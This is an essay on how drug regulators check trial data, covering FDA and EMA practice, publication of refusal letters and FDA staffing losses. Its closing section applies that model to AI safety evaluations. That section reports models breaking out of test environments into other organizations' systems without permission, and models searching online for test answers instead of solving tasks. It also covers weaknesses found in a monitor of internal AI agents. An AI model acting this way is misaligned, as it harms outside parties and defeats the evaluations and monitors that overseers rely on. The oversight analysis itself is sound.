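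The policy's second phase, in which EMA would also release individual patient data, has not begun. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk (2023) argue in *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* that access to raw trial data could help researchers model risks and find new uses for existing drugs. For most drugs, EMA currently has no patient-level datasets to publish.

Independent researchers can do a serious check of a drug's trials using only the study reports. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, obtained the reports on the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), first in part from EMA and later in full from the drug's maker, Roche. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it kept people out of the hospital.

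A year later another team, with funding from Roche, analyzed patient-level data from Roche's trials in adults. It reported that, in patients whose flu was confirmed by a test, the drug shortened symptoms by about 25 hours and cut hospital admissions by more than half. When the team included everyone who had received treatment, the drug shortened symptoms by about 18 hours, almost the same as Cochrane's estimate. For symptoms, at least, the choice of patients affected the result much more than the type of data did.

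### Do patient-level data change decisions?

The FDA and EMA usually reach the same decision about a drug, which suggests that reanalysis does not often change the outcome. Mwango Kashoki of the FDA and colleagues from both agencies compared the decisions on 107 applications for new drugs from 2014 through 2016. The agencies agreed on 91 percent at first, and on 98 percent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a decision to be reconsidered. They disagreed mainly because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, sometimes from the same trials and sometimes because the company had sent them different ones.

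This limits how much the FDA's datasets can be changing approval decisions, but it is weak evidence that they are useless, because the two agencies are not independent. They have exchanged confidential information since 2003, and the FDA often decides first, so European assessors may know what its reviewers found. A company that expects the FDA to rerun its analysis also has a reason to get the numbers right, and it will usually send tables from the same analysis to Europe. EMA may therefore benefit from the FDA's checking without doing any. The comparison also provides little evidence about warnings and dosing, which a recount of side effects would be more likely to affect.

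The disagreements over drugs discussed earlier are instructive:

| Drug | FDA | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban after acute coronary syndrome | Refused three times, 2012–2014 | Approved in 2013 for patients with signs of heart muscle damage |
| Eteplirsen | Accelerated approval in 2016 | Refused in 2018 |
| Aducanumab | Accelerated approval in 2021 | Committee recommended refusal in 2021; Biogen withdrew the application |
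| Elevidys | Accelerated approval in 2023, broader approval in 2024 | Committee recommended refusal in 2025 |

For the last three drugs, the European Medicines Agency was stricter than the FDA, even though it normally gets less data. FDA staff who had the datasets also argued against approving each drug, so the two agencies' experts were often closer in their views than the decisions suggest. The agencies disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept, which is a judgment that more data can't settle.

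Rivaroxaban is the best candidate for a case where patients' records made the difference, because Thomas Marciniak's objections came from reading them closely. But the trial's main weakness, missing follow-up, is visible in a summary table, and the rough tipping-point calculation needs only the published counts.

For drugs approved from 2011 through 2015, the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA. Analyzing patient-level data therefore need not make a regulator slow, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that analysis, because the FDA also has more in-house reviewers and counts review time differently.

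The change in December 2028 could provide better evidence if researchers compared applications from just before and just after it. They could look at how many questions EMA asks, how often it narrows a drug's use and how often it finds an error in the company's analysis. The shorter deadline takes effect at the same time, which will make review times harder to compare but shouldn't much affect the count of errors. EMA would need to start counting these errors before 2028, including the ones it now finds by asking companies for more tables.

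## What the public learns from the FDA's analysis

The FDA mostly publishes its own reviewers' work, while the EMA publishes companies' study reports. By law, the FDA must post its review package within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package contains the staff's written assessments, the signing official's memo, the label and some of the correspondence with the company. Ellis Unger's case against eteplirsen is public because it was in such a package.

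The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as manufacturing methods, and FDA staff black these out before posting a package. At the FDA's 2020 workshop on its review process, outside participants complained about redactions in unexpected places, such as the summary of clinical studies, and argued that nothing about a drug's safety or effectiveness should be secret. A federal panel had already urged Congress in 1977 to put scientific data about new drugs in the public domain, according to Ulrich and Lurie (2025), in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*. A bill that included many of the panel's ideas failed the next year.

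How much the FDA releases depends on what happens to the application:

| Event | What the FDA releases |
|---|---|
| It approves a new active ingredient | The review package, within 30 days |
| It approves a new use of an existing drug | Often nothing until three people have asked for the package |
| It holds an advisory committee meeting | Briefing papers shortly before, and slides and a transcript afterwards |
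| It refuses approval | Since 2025 the complete response letter, with interruptions |
| It refuses to accept an application for review | Nothing |
| The company withdraws before a decision | Usually nothing |

The public's view of the FDA's analysis has a large gap for new uses of drugs, because companies filed 257 such applications in fiscal 2024, compared with 117 for new products. The gap is larger for uses the FDA refused. The public knows about Thomas Marciniak's objections to using rivaroxaban after a heart attack largely because the FDA took that application to a committee. In *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025), Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School said the FDA has held committee meetings for only 5 to 10 percent of new drug approvals and is now cutting back on them.

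Anyone can request other documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but getting them may take a long time. In fiscal 2024 the FDA finished 30 percent of complex requests within the 20-working-day target, and it ended the year with almost 4,000 requests and appeals unresolved. It then dismissed many of the staff who handle requests, though it later reinstated some.

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files and in the journals

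Review packages show which trials never reached a journal, because companies have to tell the FDA about their failures too.

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team then looked for a journal article on each trial and compared its conclusion with the FDA's.

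| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51 percent of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have found that 94 percent were.

Most of the difference came from the 22 unpublished unfavorable trials. The 11 unfavorable trials published as positive are more troubling, because readers had no way to notice the change. In each, the planned primary result was not statistically significant, and the article presented another result as the main one. The FDA's reviewers knew which result was primary because they had the protocol.

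Turner's team also calculated the effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by how much patients' scores vary. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published articles overstated the benefit by about a third. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team combined its trials. The team could not determine whether the companies didn't submit the missing trials, the journals rejected them, or both.

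In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive. Articles accurately reported seven of the other 15, and the remaining eight were either unpublished or published as positive. The published articles overstated the effect size by about 0.05, half as much as in the earlier comparison.

That is a real improvement, although four drugs is a small sample. One likely reason is that in 2005 journals began requiring companies to register trials publicly, and a 2007 law made companies post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year. The FDA has not enforced the law strictly. Ulrich and Lurie report that sponsors posted results late for 1,165 of 2,851 trials in fiscal 2022. Yet from 2013 to April 2021 the agency sent only 57 preliminary warnings. Ninety percent of the recipients supplied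 the missing results, in a median of three weeks, so more warnings would probably get more results posted.

### What peer reviewers cannot see

An article can report the main result accurately and still omit problems that the FDA finds in the patient-level data. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences made this argument in JAMA Oncology in 2025, Craven reported. They compared published trials of three cancer drugs with what FDA staff told advisory committees:

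- Olaparib, for prostate cancer. The FDA found that patients without a mutation in the BRCA genes might do worse on the drug, and limited approval to patients with one. The researchers said nobody could have discovered this from the published report.
- Sotorasib, for lung cancer. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. More patients dropped out of one group than the other, the doctors' readings of scans favored sotorasib, and the company had asked for some scans to be read again, which changed an interim result. Only the early dropouts had appeared in print.
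- Cilta-cel, a cell therapy for a blood cancer. Survival tended to be worse in the treated group for the first 10 months, partly because some patients died while waiting for their cells.

The researchers called this a pattern, but three examples are too few to establish one. They also picked drugs that the FDA had already taken to a committee, usually because it had concerns. An omission doesn't always mean that the article reached the wrong conclusion. The committee voted unanimously that cilta-cel's benefits outweighed its risks, though a patient deciding whether to have the treatment would still want to know about the first 10 months.

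But there is a convincing explanation for the omissions. Peer reviewers normally see the manuscript and not the data, so even careful reviewers couldn't have found most of these problems. Journals also rarely mention what FDA inspectors found.

The researchers want regulators to publish their analyses in academic journals. Kesselheim thought this was a natural step but doubted that the shrinking agency would have time. Joseph Ross of Yale suggested that the National Library of Medicine index the review packages, so that a doctor searching for evidence on a drug would find the FDA's analysis alongside journal articles. Ross's idea seems better because the FDA has already written the reviews and few doctors know where to look for them.

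### One review in place of several

The packages used to contain separate reviews by the medical officer, the statistician and the other specialists, so a reader could follow one person's reasoning, such as the statistician's, from start to finish. The FDA's drug center later began combining disciplines in one document, and around 2019 it introduced the integrated review, which the team writes together. By October 2020, 17 of its divisions had adopted the format.

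An integrated review opens with an executive summary of the decision and the reasons for it. The next part covers the main issues, combining the disciplines, and the last contains detailed analyses and any written dissents. The FDA said it made the change because the old reviews repeated one another, did little to explain how a team had settled questions that crossed disciplines, and took longer to write. Many outside participants at the 2020 workshop agreed that the new document was easier to use.

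The main objection to the shared review is that it can hide disagreement. The team meets early and often to discuss differences of opinion, and the review records those that remain when the FDA makes its decision. Suppose the statistician on the migraine drug thinks in month four that the trial failed, but her colleagues change her mind by month nine. Under the old system, she might have explained both the problem and her change of mind in her own review. In a shared document, the team may consider the matter settled and leave it out.

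The FDA responds that the format is as detailed as before, that the executive summary describes important differences, and that dissenters can add their own statements. This answer works better for reviewers who are willing to dissent formally than for those who merely have doubts. MacGregor and colleagues counted disagreements over 174 drugs by reading published reviews, and a similar count today would probably miss more of them.

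Workshop participants also raised a legal problem. The 2007 law treats a scientific review as the work of the reviewer and forbids managers to alter it once it is final. Congress seems to have assumed that each reviewer would write one, and participants doubted that a jointly written document clearly complies. They asked the FDA to publish the integrated review alongside the specialists' own memos. The FDA would save less time than it had hoped, but this would largely meet both objections.

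### How outsiders get patients' records

No review package contains the patient-level data, which the FDA keeps confidential to protect companies' commercial interests and patients' privacy. Ross pointed out that companies gave the FDA their data to get a drug approved and did not expect the agency to publish them. Even the companies' written reports have mostly stayed private in the United States. In 2018 the FDA began a pilot to publish clinical study reports for nine drugs whose makers agreed, but most companies were reluctant. The agency published one and ended the pilot in 2020.

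Researchers who want the records usually have to ask the company. Several large drug makers take requests through shared websites, including ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, Vivli and the Yale Open Data Access Project, which Ross helps to run. The researcher submits a proposal with an analysis plan, and a panel, usually independent of the company, judges its scientific merit. If the panel approves the proposal, the researcher signs a contract and typically works on the data inside a secure online system, exporting only the results. The Yale-led team that reanalyzed 33 rosiglitazone trials got its data from GlaxoSmithKline this way.

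Outsiders can learn a lot by reanalyzing a trial's data, but the work is hard, as Study 329 shows. This trial tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents, and a 2001 article called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalyzed the data according to the original protocol and found no benefit over placebo, and more suicidal and self-injurious behavior on paroxetine than the 2001 article had reported. GlaxoSmithKline let the researchers read the patients' case report forms only through a remote computer screen, and checking about a third of the forms took roughly 1,000 hours.

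Most researchers get less than this. To protect privacy, companies usually shift dates and remove the written descriptions of individual cases, so an outsider could recalculate a hazard ratio but could not reassess whether a particular patient had a heart attack. Companies also commonly wait until a drug is approved before sharing its trial data, so the records of refused or abandoned drugs are the hardest to get.

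### Publishing the reasons for a refusal

For decades the FDA also kept its complete response letters secret. Its regulations forbid it to disclose that an unapproved application exists unless someone has already made that public, and releasing a letter would reveal the application. This was a weak reason in practice because, according to Ulrich and Lurie, the FDA found that companies had announced 97.6 percent of the applications they filed in 2016.

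Companies could describe the letters as they liked. In 2015 Lurie, who then worked at the FDA, and colleagues compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The companies mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusing approval, or 14 percent, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In seven letters the FDA noted a higher death rate among treated patients, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

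An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but industry objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, supported the idea and then dropped it. He later said the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, not industry's objections.

Makary revived the plan. In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters, most of them already public because it had later approved the drugs. In September it added 89 for drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new ones promptly (Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected*, covered the announcement). The policy has since stopped and started:

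- In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It complained that the agency gave companies too little say and had left confidential details in several letters. The FDA paused publication, Fierce Biotech learned in July.
- On July 10, days after confirming the pause, the FDA posted a new batch. Citeline counted 14 letters and BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16.
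- On November 12 Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that publication had apparently stopped again.
- By December 2 the FDA had posted letters it sent to Summit and Capricor on about November 13 and 20, according to Hobbs.

So the November pause was either short or partial. A partial pause would be bad, because the FDA could then choose which refusals to explain, just as companies used to. Capricor's case shows why outsiders need to read the FDA's reasoning to weigh its accusations. The company announced that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies" and too little evidence that its Duchenne treatment worked. Wu (2026) reported in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the FDA issued its own statement accusing Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding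 and changes to the analysis plan after the fact.

The letters have already corrected some vague announcements. Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. After the FDA posted the letter, the company gave a fuller account, according to PharmaVoice. The first radiologists who read the trial's scans had not found the agent superior, so Ascelia trained three new ones to reread them. The FDA thought knowledge of the first result might have biased the training. Ascelia says the new readers were blinded, and that it had set the procedure in advance and discussed it with the agency. As with avacopan, the dispute is over a second round of judgments made after a disappointing first one, and other companies planning to reread their scans can learn from it.

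Supporters of disclosure argue more generally that it helps companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Investors and analysts have mostly backed it too, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), saying it makes companies more accountable and helps small ones with little regulatory experience. In a 2022 survey of 1,035 American adults, 86 percent wanted the FDA to disclose why it turns drugs down.

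The companies' best argument is legal. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, said in June 2026 that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules (RAPS's *Expert*). Ulrich and Lurie want the letters public but think the FDA should change its regulations first. The FDA has proposed a rule that would stop treating the existence of an application as confidential. Before leaving, Makary also asked Congress for explicit authority.

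The commercial argument for withholding the letters is more mixed. Hogan Lovells warned in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that even a redacted letter may reveal a company's strategy or technical problems. That is a fair concern about manufacturing, because a competitor might learn something the company spent years working out. But it is a poor reason to hide why a clinical trial failed to convince the FDA, since patients volunteered for that trial and others may volunteer for the next one.

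Redaction can protect manufacturing details, but it sometimes leaves little of a letter intact. PharmaVoice found entire sections unreadable in the FDA's letter to Grace Therapeutics about a brain hemorrhage drug. It also learned more about the FDA's refusal to approve Galderma's competitor to Botox from the company than from the agency's letter. The petition's main request is that companies get notice before publication so they can contest the redactions, which is reasonable as long as they can't use it to block a letter. Notice would catch some mistakes, but the FDA would have to answer each objection, and the staff shortage that stopped Gottlieb's plan is now worse.

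## How often review changes the outcome, and what it misses

Outsiders can read the FDA's reasons for refusing individual drugs in its published refusal letters. FDA staff can also see the unpublished letters, and have counted the reasons across many drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) draws on the agency's letters and reviews for 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012.

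The FDA approved half of them, 151, on the first try. Companies later won approval for 71 of the rest, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. The other 80 drugs, about a quarter of the total, still had no approval in mid-2013. A drug's chances after a refusal depended heavily on what had gone wrong:

| Problem at the first refusal | Drugs | Approved later |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
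| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Manufacturing or labeling only | 23 | 19 (83%) |

A company can often address a safety concern with a warning or a restriction on use, but it has little to negotiate if the drug doesn't seem to work. In 11 of the refused applications, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment. The FDA approved none of those drugs during the study period.

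Many of the detailed reasons concern trial design. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose, in 20 it had chosen an endpoint that did not capture a meaningful benefit, and in 11 it had studied the wrong patients. Other drugs failed because their results conflicted. Twenty did well on one endpoint and badly on another, and 17 worked only in some trials, sites or subgroups.

Sacks and colleagues classified the FDA's objections but not how reviewers found them, so their study shows how often review as a whole changes the outcome, but not how much reanalysis contributes. A reviewer can see that a company tested only one dose without patient-level data, which would help much more in finding that a drug worked only at certain sites. Experienced reviewers sorted the objections by consensus, and another team might have drawn the categories differently.

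### Approvals despite a failed result

Review can also end better for the company than its results suggest. In a study funded mostly by the FDA, Perrine Janiaud of Stanford University and colleagues, including FDA statisticians, examined drugs that the agency had refused over effectiveness and later approved. They started with 912 applications, of which 117 had gone through more than one round of review, and found 22 that had been delayed mainly by concerns about effectiveness, according to Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline*.

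In 15 of the 22 cases, the company came back with new trials, corrected data or new subgroup analyses. In the other seven, it supplied nothing new, and the FDA reinterpreted the same evidence. Schneider (2021) reported in *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA’s ‘close call’ approvals* that some decisions changed after another division took over the application, and that in two cases the company swayed the FDA by reminding it of its past decisions. No decision memo cited the reasoning behind an earlier approval.

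The researchers looked only at drugs that were eventually approved, so they couldn't measure how often the FDA sticks to a refusal. But the seven cases show that patients' records don't always settle whether a drug should be approved. FDA reviewers had the same evidence throughout, and the agency refused the drugs before later approving them.

James Johnston of Brigham and Women's Hospital and colleagues came at this from the other end, looking for failed trials among approved drugs. Of 210 drugs approved from 2018 through 2021, 21 had missed at least one primary endpoint in a pivotal trial, meaning a trial meant to support approval, as Craven (2023), in *10% of FDA approved drugs since 2018 had pivotal trials that missed*, reported. The FDA gave these reasons for approving them anyway, sometimes more than one per drug:

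- For 13 drugs, another pivotal trial had succeeded.
- For 10, a secondary or exploratory endpoint looked good.
- For 7, an analysis devised after the results were known was favorable.

The 13 are not alarming. If a drug works and each of two trials has an 80 percent chance of detecting that, at least one trial will fail 36 percent of the time. The seven, about 3 percent of the 210 drugs, are harder to defend because companies and the FDA agree on plans to prevent after-the-fact analyses. The study covered only approved drugs, so it can't show how many drugs with similar failures the FDA turned away.

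The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 of the 278 drugs that the FDA's drug center had granted accelerated approval through 2021. Such approvals usually rely on a surrogate endpoint. Three of the 24 raised concerns: aducanumab, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, an injection meant to prevent preterm birth.

The inspectors picked ten of the 24 drugs because people they interviewed had named them as worrying, and drew only the other 14 at random, so three in 24 is not a rate for the whole program. Even if all 14 had had no problems, a sample that small would be compatible with problems in nearly a fifth of the remaining approvals. The inspectors also looked at procedure and did not judge whether any decision was right.

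The FDA approved aducanumab and eteplirsen after evaluating analyses that were not in the companies' original plans. So reanalysis can help a drug's case as well as weaken it. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application, but the agency declined.

### What nobody has counted

No study appears to have measured how often a reanalysis alone reverses a company's result. Famous cases such as avacopan and rofecoxib can't be used to estimate the rate, because they drew attention for having gone wrong. The close agreement between American and European regulators' decisions is only indirect evidence of how often this happens.

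The FDA could fairly easily count how often reanalysis changes a company's result. For each application, it could record the company's main result, the result when a reviewer reran the planned analysis, the result after any changes the reviewer thought necessary, and the reason for each difference. Reviewers already calculate most of these numbers, but they are scattered across hundreds of review documents, and the documents for refused drugs are mostly secret. Outsiders couldn't even repeat the count by Sacks and colleagues unless the FDA published its letters in full.

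### Does expecting a check make companies more careful?

Even a perfect count would leave out the errors that companies avoided because they expected the FDA to look. If this deterrence argument is right, a reanalysis that finds nothing may still have been worth doing. The argument certainly holds for small errors, since companies run the FDA's automatic data checks on their own files before submitting them and would have less reason to do so if nobody at the agency opened the files.

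Whether it holds for large things depends on the stakes. Suppose that shading an analysis would bring a company $500 million if nobody noticed and cost it $1 billion if the FDA found out. Shading pays on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in three:

500 / (500 + 1,000) = 0.33

Reviewers who reliably rerun the main analysis will do better than that. But if an honest analysis shows that the trial failed, and the drug is the company's only product, the company has little left to lose, and discovery might cost it only $50 million. Shading the results then pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds 91 percent, so deterrence is weakest for the companies most tempted to do it.

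The prospect of FDA reanalysis can also shift the problem from a company's arithmetic to the judgments that feed into it. The company has no reason to falsify calculations it expects the FDA to check, but it might still influence those judgments, as ChemoCentryx did with avacopan.

The little evidence available suggests that some companies don't follow even direct instructions. The FDA rarely refuses to accept an application for review. In 26.2 percent of its refusal letters, the agency noted that the company had ignored advice it received before submitting, according to *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. This is weak evidence against deterrence, since the companies that took the advice never got a letter. It also concerns missing material rather than dishonest analysis.

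A proper test of deterrence would compare companies that expect a check with companies that don't. Europe will make this possible when it starts to require patient-level data in December 2028. Companies that sell only in Europe have mostly not had to expect a regulator to reanalyze their trial data, while those that also file with the FDA have. European agencies could request the datasets for a sample of applications from before and after the change and count the errors in each company's main results. If errors fell only among the Europe-only companies, that would be good evidence of deterrence. But few companies sell only in Europe, and they tend to be small.

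The FDA could run a cleaner experiment by randomly assigning trials to two groups as they start. It would tell sponsors in one group that outside experts will later recount every endpoint event, and do the same recount in the other group without warning the sponsors. If the original counts were more accurate in the warned group, the warning would have caused the difference. This would take years and a lot of staff time, which may be why nobody seems to have tried it.

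### Flaws that no recalculation can repair

Reanalyzing a trial can't show how patients would have done on a treatment the trial didn't include. Sacks and colleagues found 20 drugs that had beaten placebo but that the FDA judged inadequate compared with standard treatment, for conditions including schizophrenia and irregular heartbeat. The agency could tell because it knew from other trials how well existing drugs worked. If a company compares its drug with a weak competitor and nobody has good data on a stronger one, a reviewer can only object to the trial's design.

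Trials can be too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, there is still about a 5 percent chance that no cases will appear among 3,000 trial patients. Among a million later users, about 1,000 would develop it. Short trials can also miss harms that take years to appear. Valdecoxib (Bextra), a painkiller from the same class as rofecoxib, left the market in 2005 because of serious heart and skin reactions. Of the drugs approved during the 12 years that Sacks and colleagues studied, it was the only one withdrawn for safety reasons. That is reassuring, though their follow-up was short for the drugs approved last.

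The FDA approved hydroxyprogesterone caproate in 2011 based on a surrogate endpoint. The drug reduced preterm births, which the agency thought reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. The statistical reviewer had doubts about relying on a single trial but eventually agreed to leave most of them to a confirmatory trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit for patients and no reduction in preterm births. Recounting the births in the first trial could not have shown whether the result would repeat or whether fewer preterm births meant healthier babies. The FDA moved to withdraw approval in 2020, but the company demanded a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

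Review also misses trials whose data the FDA never receives. Companies have to describe the trials they abandoned, but the FDA may not know about one that a company ran abroad and left out. More often, the data are missing because the company hasn't finished a trial it promised. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial, for example, missed its 2021 completion date. In 2022 the inspector general found that more than a third of accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed their planned completion dates, four of them by over five years. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found hundreds of required follow-up studies behind schedule.

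### Fewer people to do the checking

The FDA now has far fewer people to do any of this. FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* page gives the headcounts:

| | October 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug center | 6,044 | 4,951 | 4,888 |
| Biologics center | 1,373 | 1,149 | 1,122 |

The drug center lost 18 percent of its staff in one fiscal year. In the last three months of that year, 746 people left and six joined. The figures don't separate statisticians and medical reviewers from other staff, so the center could have lost more or less than 18 percent of its reviewing capacity.

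In November 2025 the FDA said it was filling 1,050 posts, according to Fierce Biotech. Pink Sheet reported in April that the drug center hired more people in early 2026, but departures still outnumbered hires. By July the FDA had about 2,200 open positions, and in November it still had more than 1,000. Many managers with decades of experience left under the early retirement program. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader who used to work at the agency, told PharmaVoice that remaining staff were overworked and sometimes covering subjects outside their expertise.

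The top jobs have been just as unsettled. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, George Tidmarsh and Richard Pazdur each served as acting or permanent director of the drug center in 2025, according to Venable's *Dr. Pazdur in at CDER, Leadership Developments in Key FDA Offices*. Tracy Beth Høeg and Michael Davis followed as acting directors. The administration filled the top drug and vaccine jobs in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *FDA fills four senior roles* (2026).

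The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas took over as acting commissioner. In November the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, before the Senate committee could vote (Shutt, 2026, *FDA will have to wait for a permanent commissioner*). Diamantas then resigned, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner returned as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). This matters for reanalysis because a reviewer's appeal ends with the center director or the commissioner, and an official who arrived last month has had little time to learn whose judgment to trust.

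Endpoints News found that the FDA met its review dates for nearly all 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, included new uses as well as new drugs and found that 78 percent of approvals in the second half of the year came on time, compared with the usual 85 to 90 percent. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, a summary by the consulting firm The FDA Group, cites both figures. The FDA may be prioritizing its most visible reviews and letting others run late.

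Both counts also leave out refusals. Jungman wondered whether a team about to miss its deadline might gain time by sending a complete response letter, which would count as meeting the deadline. That is speculation so far, and the investment bank Jefferies found that refusals in 2025 were in line with past years.

The FDA can meet the same deadline whether a statistician rebuilds the migraine trial's result from the patients' diaries or just reruns the company's program, so deadline figures don't measure how thorough a review was. The agency doesn't appear to publish how closely its reviewers check each application, so a decline in thoroughness would be hard for outsiders to see. They have only anecdotes, such as companies' complaints to PharmaVoice about off-target questions from newer reviewers.

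Staff departures may affect the FDA's early advice to companies before they affect its reviews. In November 2025, eight leaders of companies and institutions told BioCentury that departures were slowing their contacts with the agency and weakening its guidance on early and mid-stage trials. Most spoke anonymously, and companies always want faster answers. But companies settle their doses in those trials, and Sacks and colleagues found that an unsettled dose was one of the most common reasons for refusal. If the advice has become worse, the resulting failed applications will not reach the FDA for several years.

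## Applying the drug-review model to developers' AI evaluations

Like drug companies, the companies that build the most capable AI models run the safety tests on their own products, decide which results to publish, and make more money if the results look reassuring. But no agency routinely recalculates the results from the individual test records, as FDA statisticians do with a drug trial.

The tests are called evaluations, and many of them look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or doing AI research with little human help. The developer gives the model a set of tasks, often with a computer to work on, and a program or a person scores each attempt. The developer compares the score with a threshold in its own safety policy. If the score reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model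 back.

The public usually gets a summary of a developer's evaluations. One of the fuller ones is the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It spends about 60 pages on the risk that a model will act against the company's intentions, and has a section on the limits of the argument. Unlike a drug company's submission, it also includes a review of the assessment by the product itself, Claude.

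### Matching the parts

| Drug review | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Statistical analysis plan | A test plan that fixes the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the threshold before anyone runs the model |
| Patient-level data | The full transcript, score and settings of every run (one attempt at one task) |
| Site inspection | Examining the test computers, their logs and staff records, and interviewing the people who ran the tests |
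| Dissent procedures | A right to put a disagreement in writing and take it higher without retaliation |

Developers, like drug companies, need to plan their analysis in advance, because someone who chooses the rules after seeing the scores can often get the answer they want. A developer can give the model one attempt at each task or ten, stop it after an hour or a day, and count a half-finished answer as a success or a failure.

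The threshold also has to stay fixed. Anthropic lists changes to two of its thresholds since its previous risk report, one for models that automate AI research and one for models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons. The company may have had good reasons, since a threshold written for last year's models can turn out to be badly worded, but it both sets the thresholds and decides when to change them. Developers could adapt the FDA's special protocol assessment, in which the agency and a company agree on a trial design in writing. A developer could file a dated plan with an outside body before testing, and any later change would apply only to the next model.

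A transcript records what the model received and produced during a run, including its instructions, the commands it ran, the results, and its written reasoning if the developer keeps it. The settings specify the exact model version, its tools and time limit, and whether the developer switched off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

A standard format for these records is less of a problem than it was for drug data in the 1990s. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software that runs evaluations and saves each run's messages, score, errors and settings in a log file. In 2025 the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project led from Princeton University, collected logs from more than 20,000 runs and used AI to help read them. In some runs the model had searched online for the test instead of solving the task, which nobody could have learned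 from the scores alone.

Site inspection has a rough precedent at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found weaknesses in the system as of July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this, whereas an FDA inspector who found serious violations could return to check.

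Inspectors would also have reason to look at the test computers. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. If a model could reach the internet when the company thought it could not, the company's description of the test was wrong, and the resulting score may also be wrong.

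Of the FDA's review practices, its dissent procedures have the weakest counterpart at AI developers. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An FDA reviewer's objection goes into a file that the public may eventually read, as Tristan Massie's did on aducanumab. At an AI developer, the public may learn of an objection only if somebody leaks it. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, protects some safety employees who report serious dangers, but it does little for an evaluator who merely thinks a test was too easy to pass. Developers could attach written dissents to their risk reports without waiting for a law.

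### Twenty successes out of a hundred

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer systems. The test has 100 tasks, and the developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds on 30 or more. The model succeeds on 20, so the developer reports a score of 20 percent, which is below the threshold, and releases the model.

The run-level records might include these three failures:

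| Task | How the run ended | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | The model submitted a wrong answer | 0 |
| 42 | The test computer ran out of memory after three hours | 0 |
| 58 | The model refused to attempt the task | 0 |

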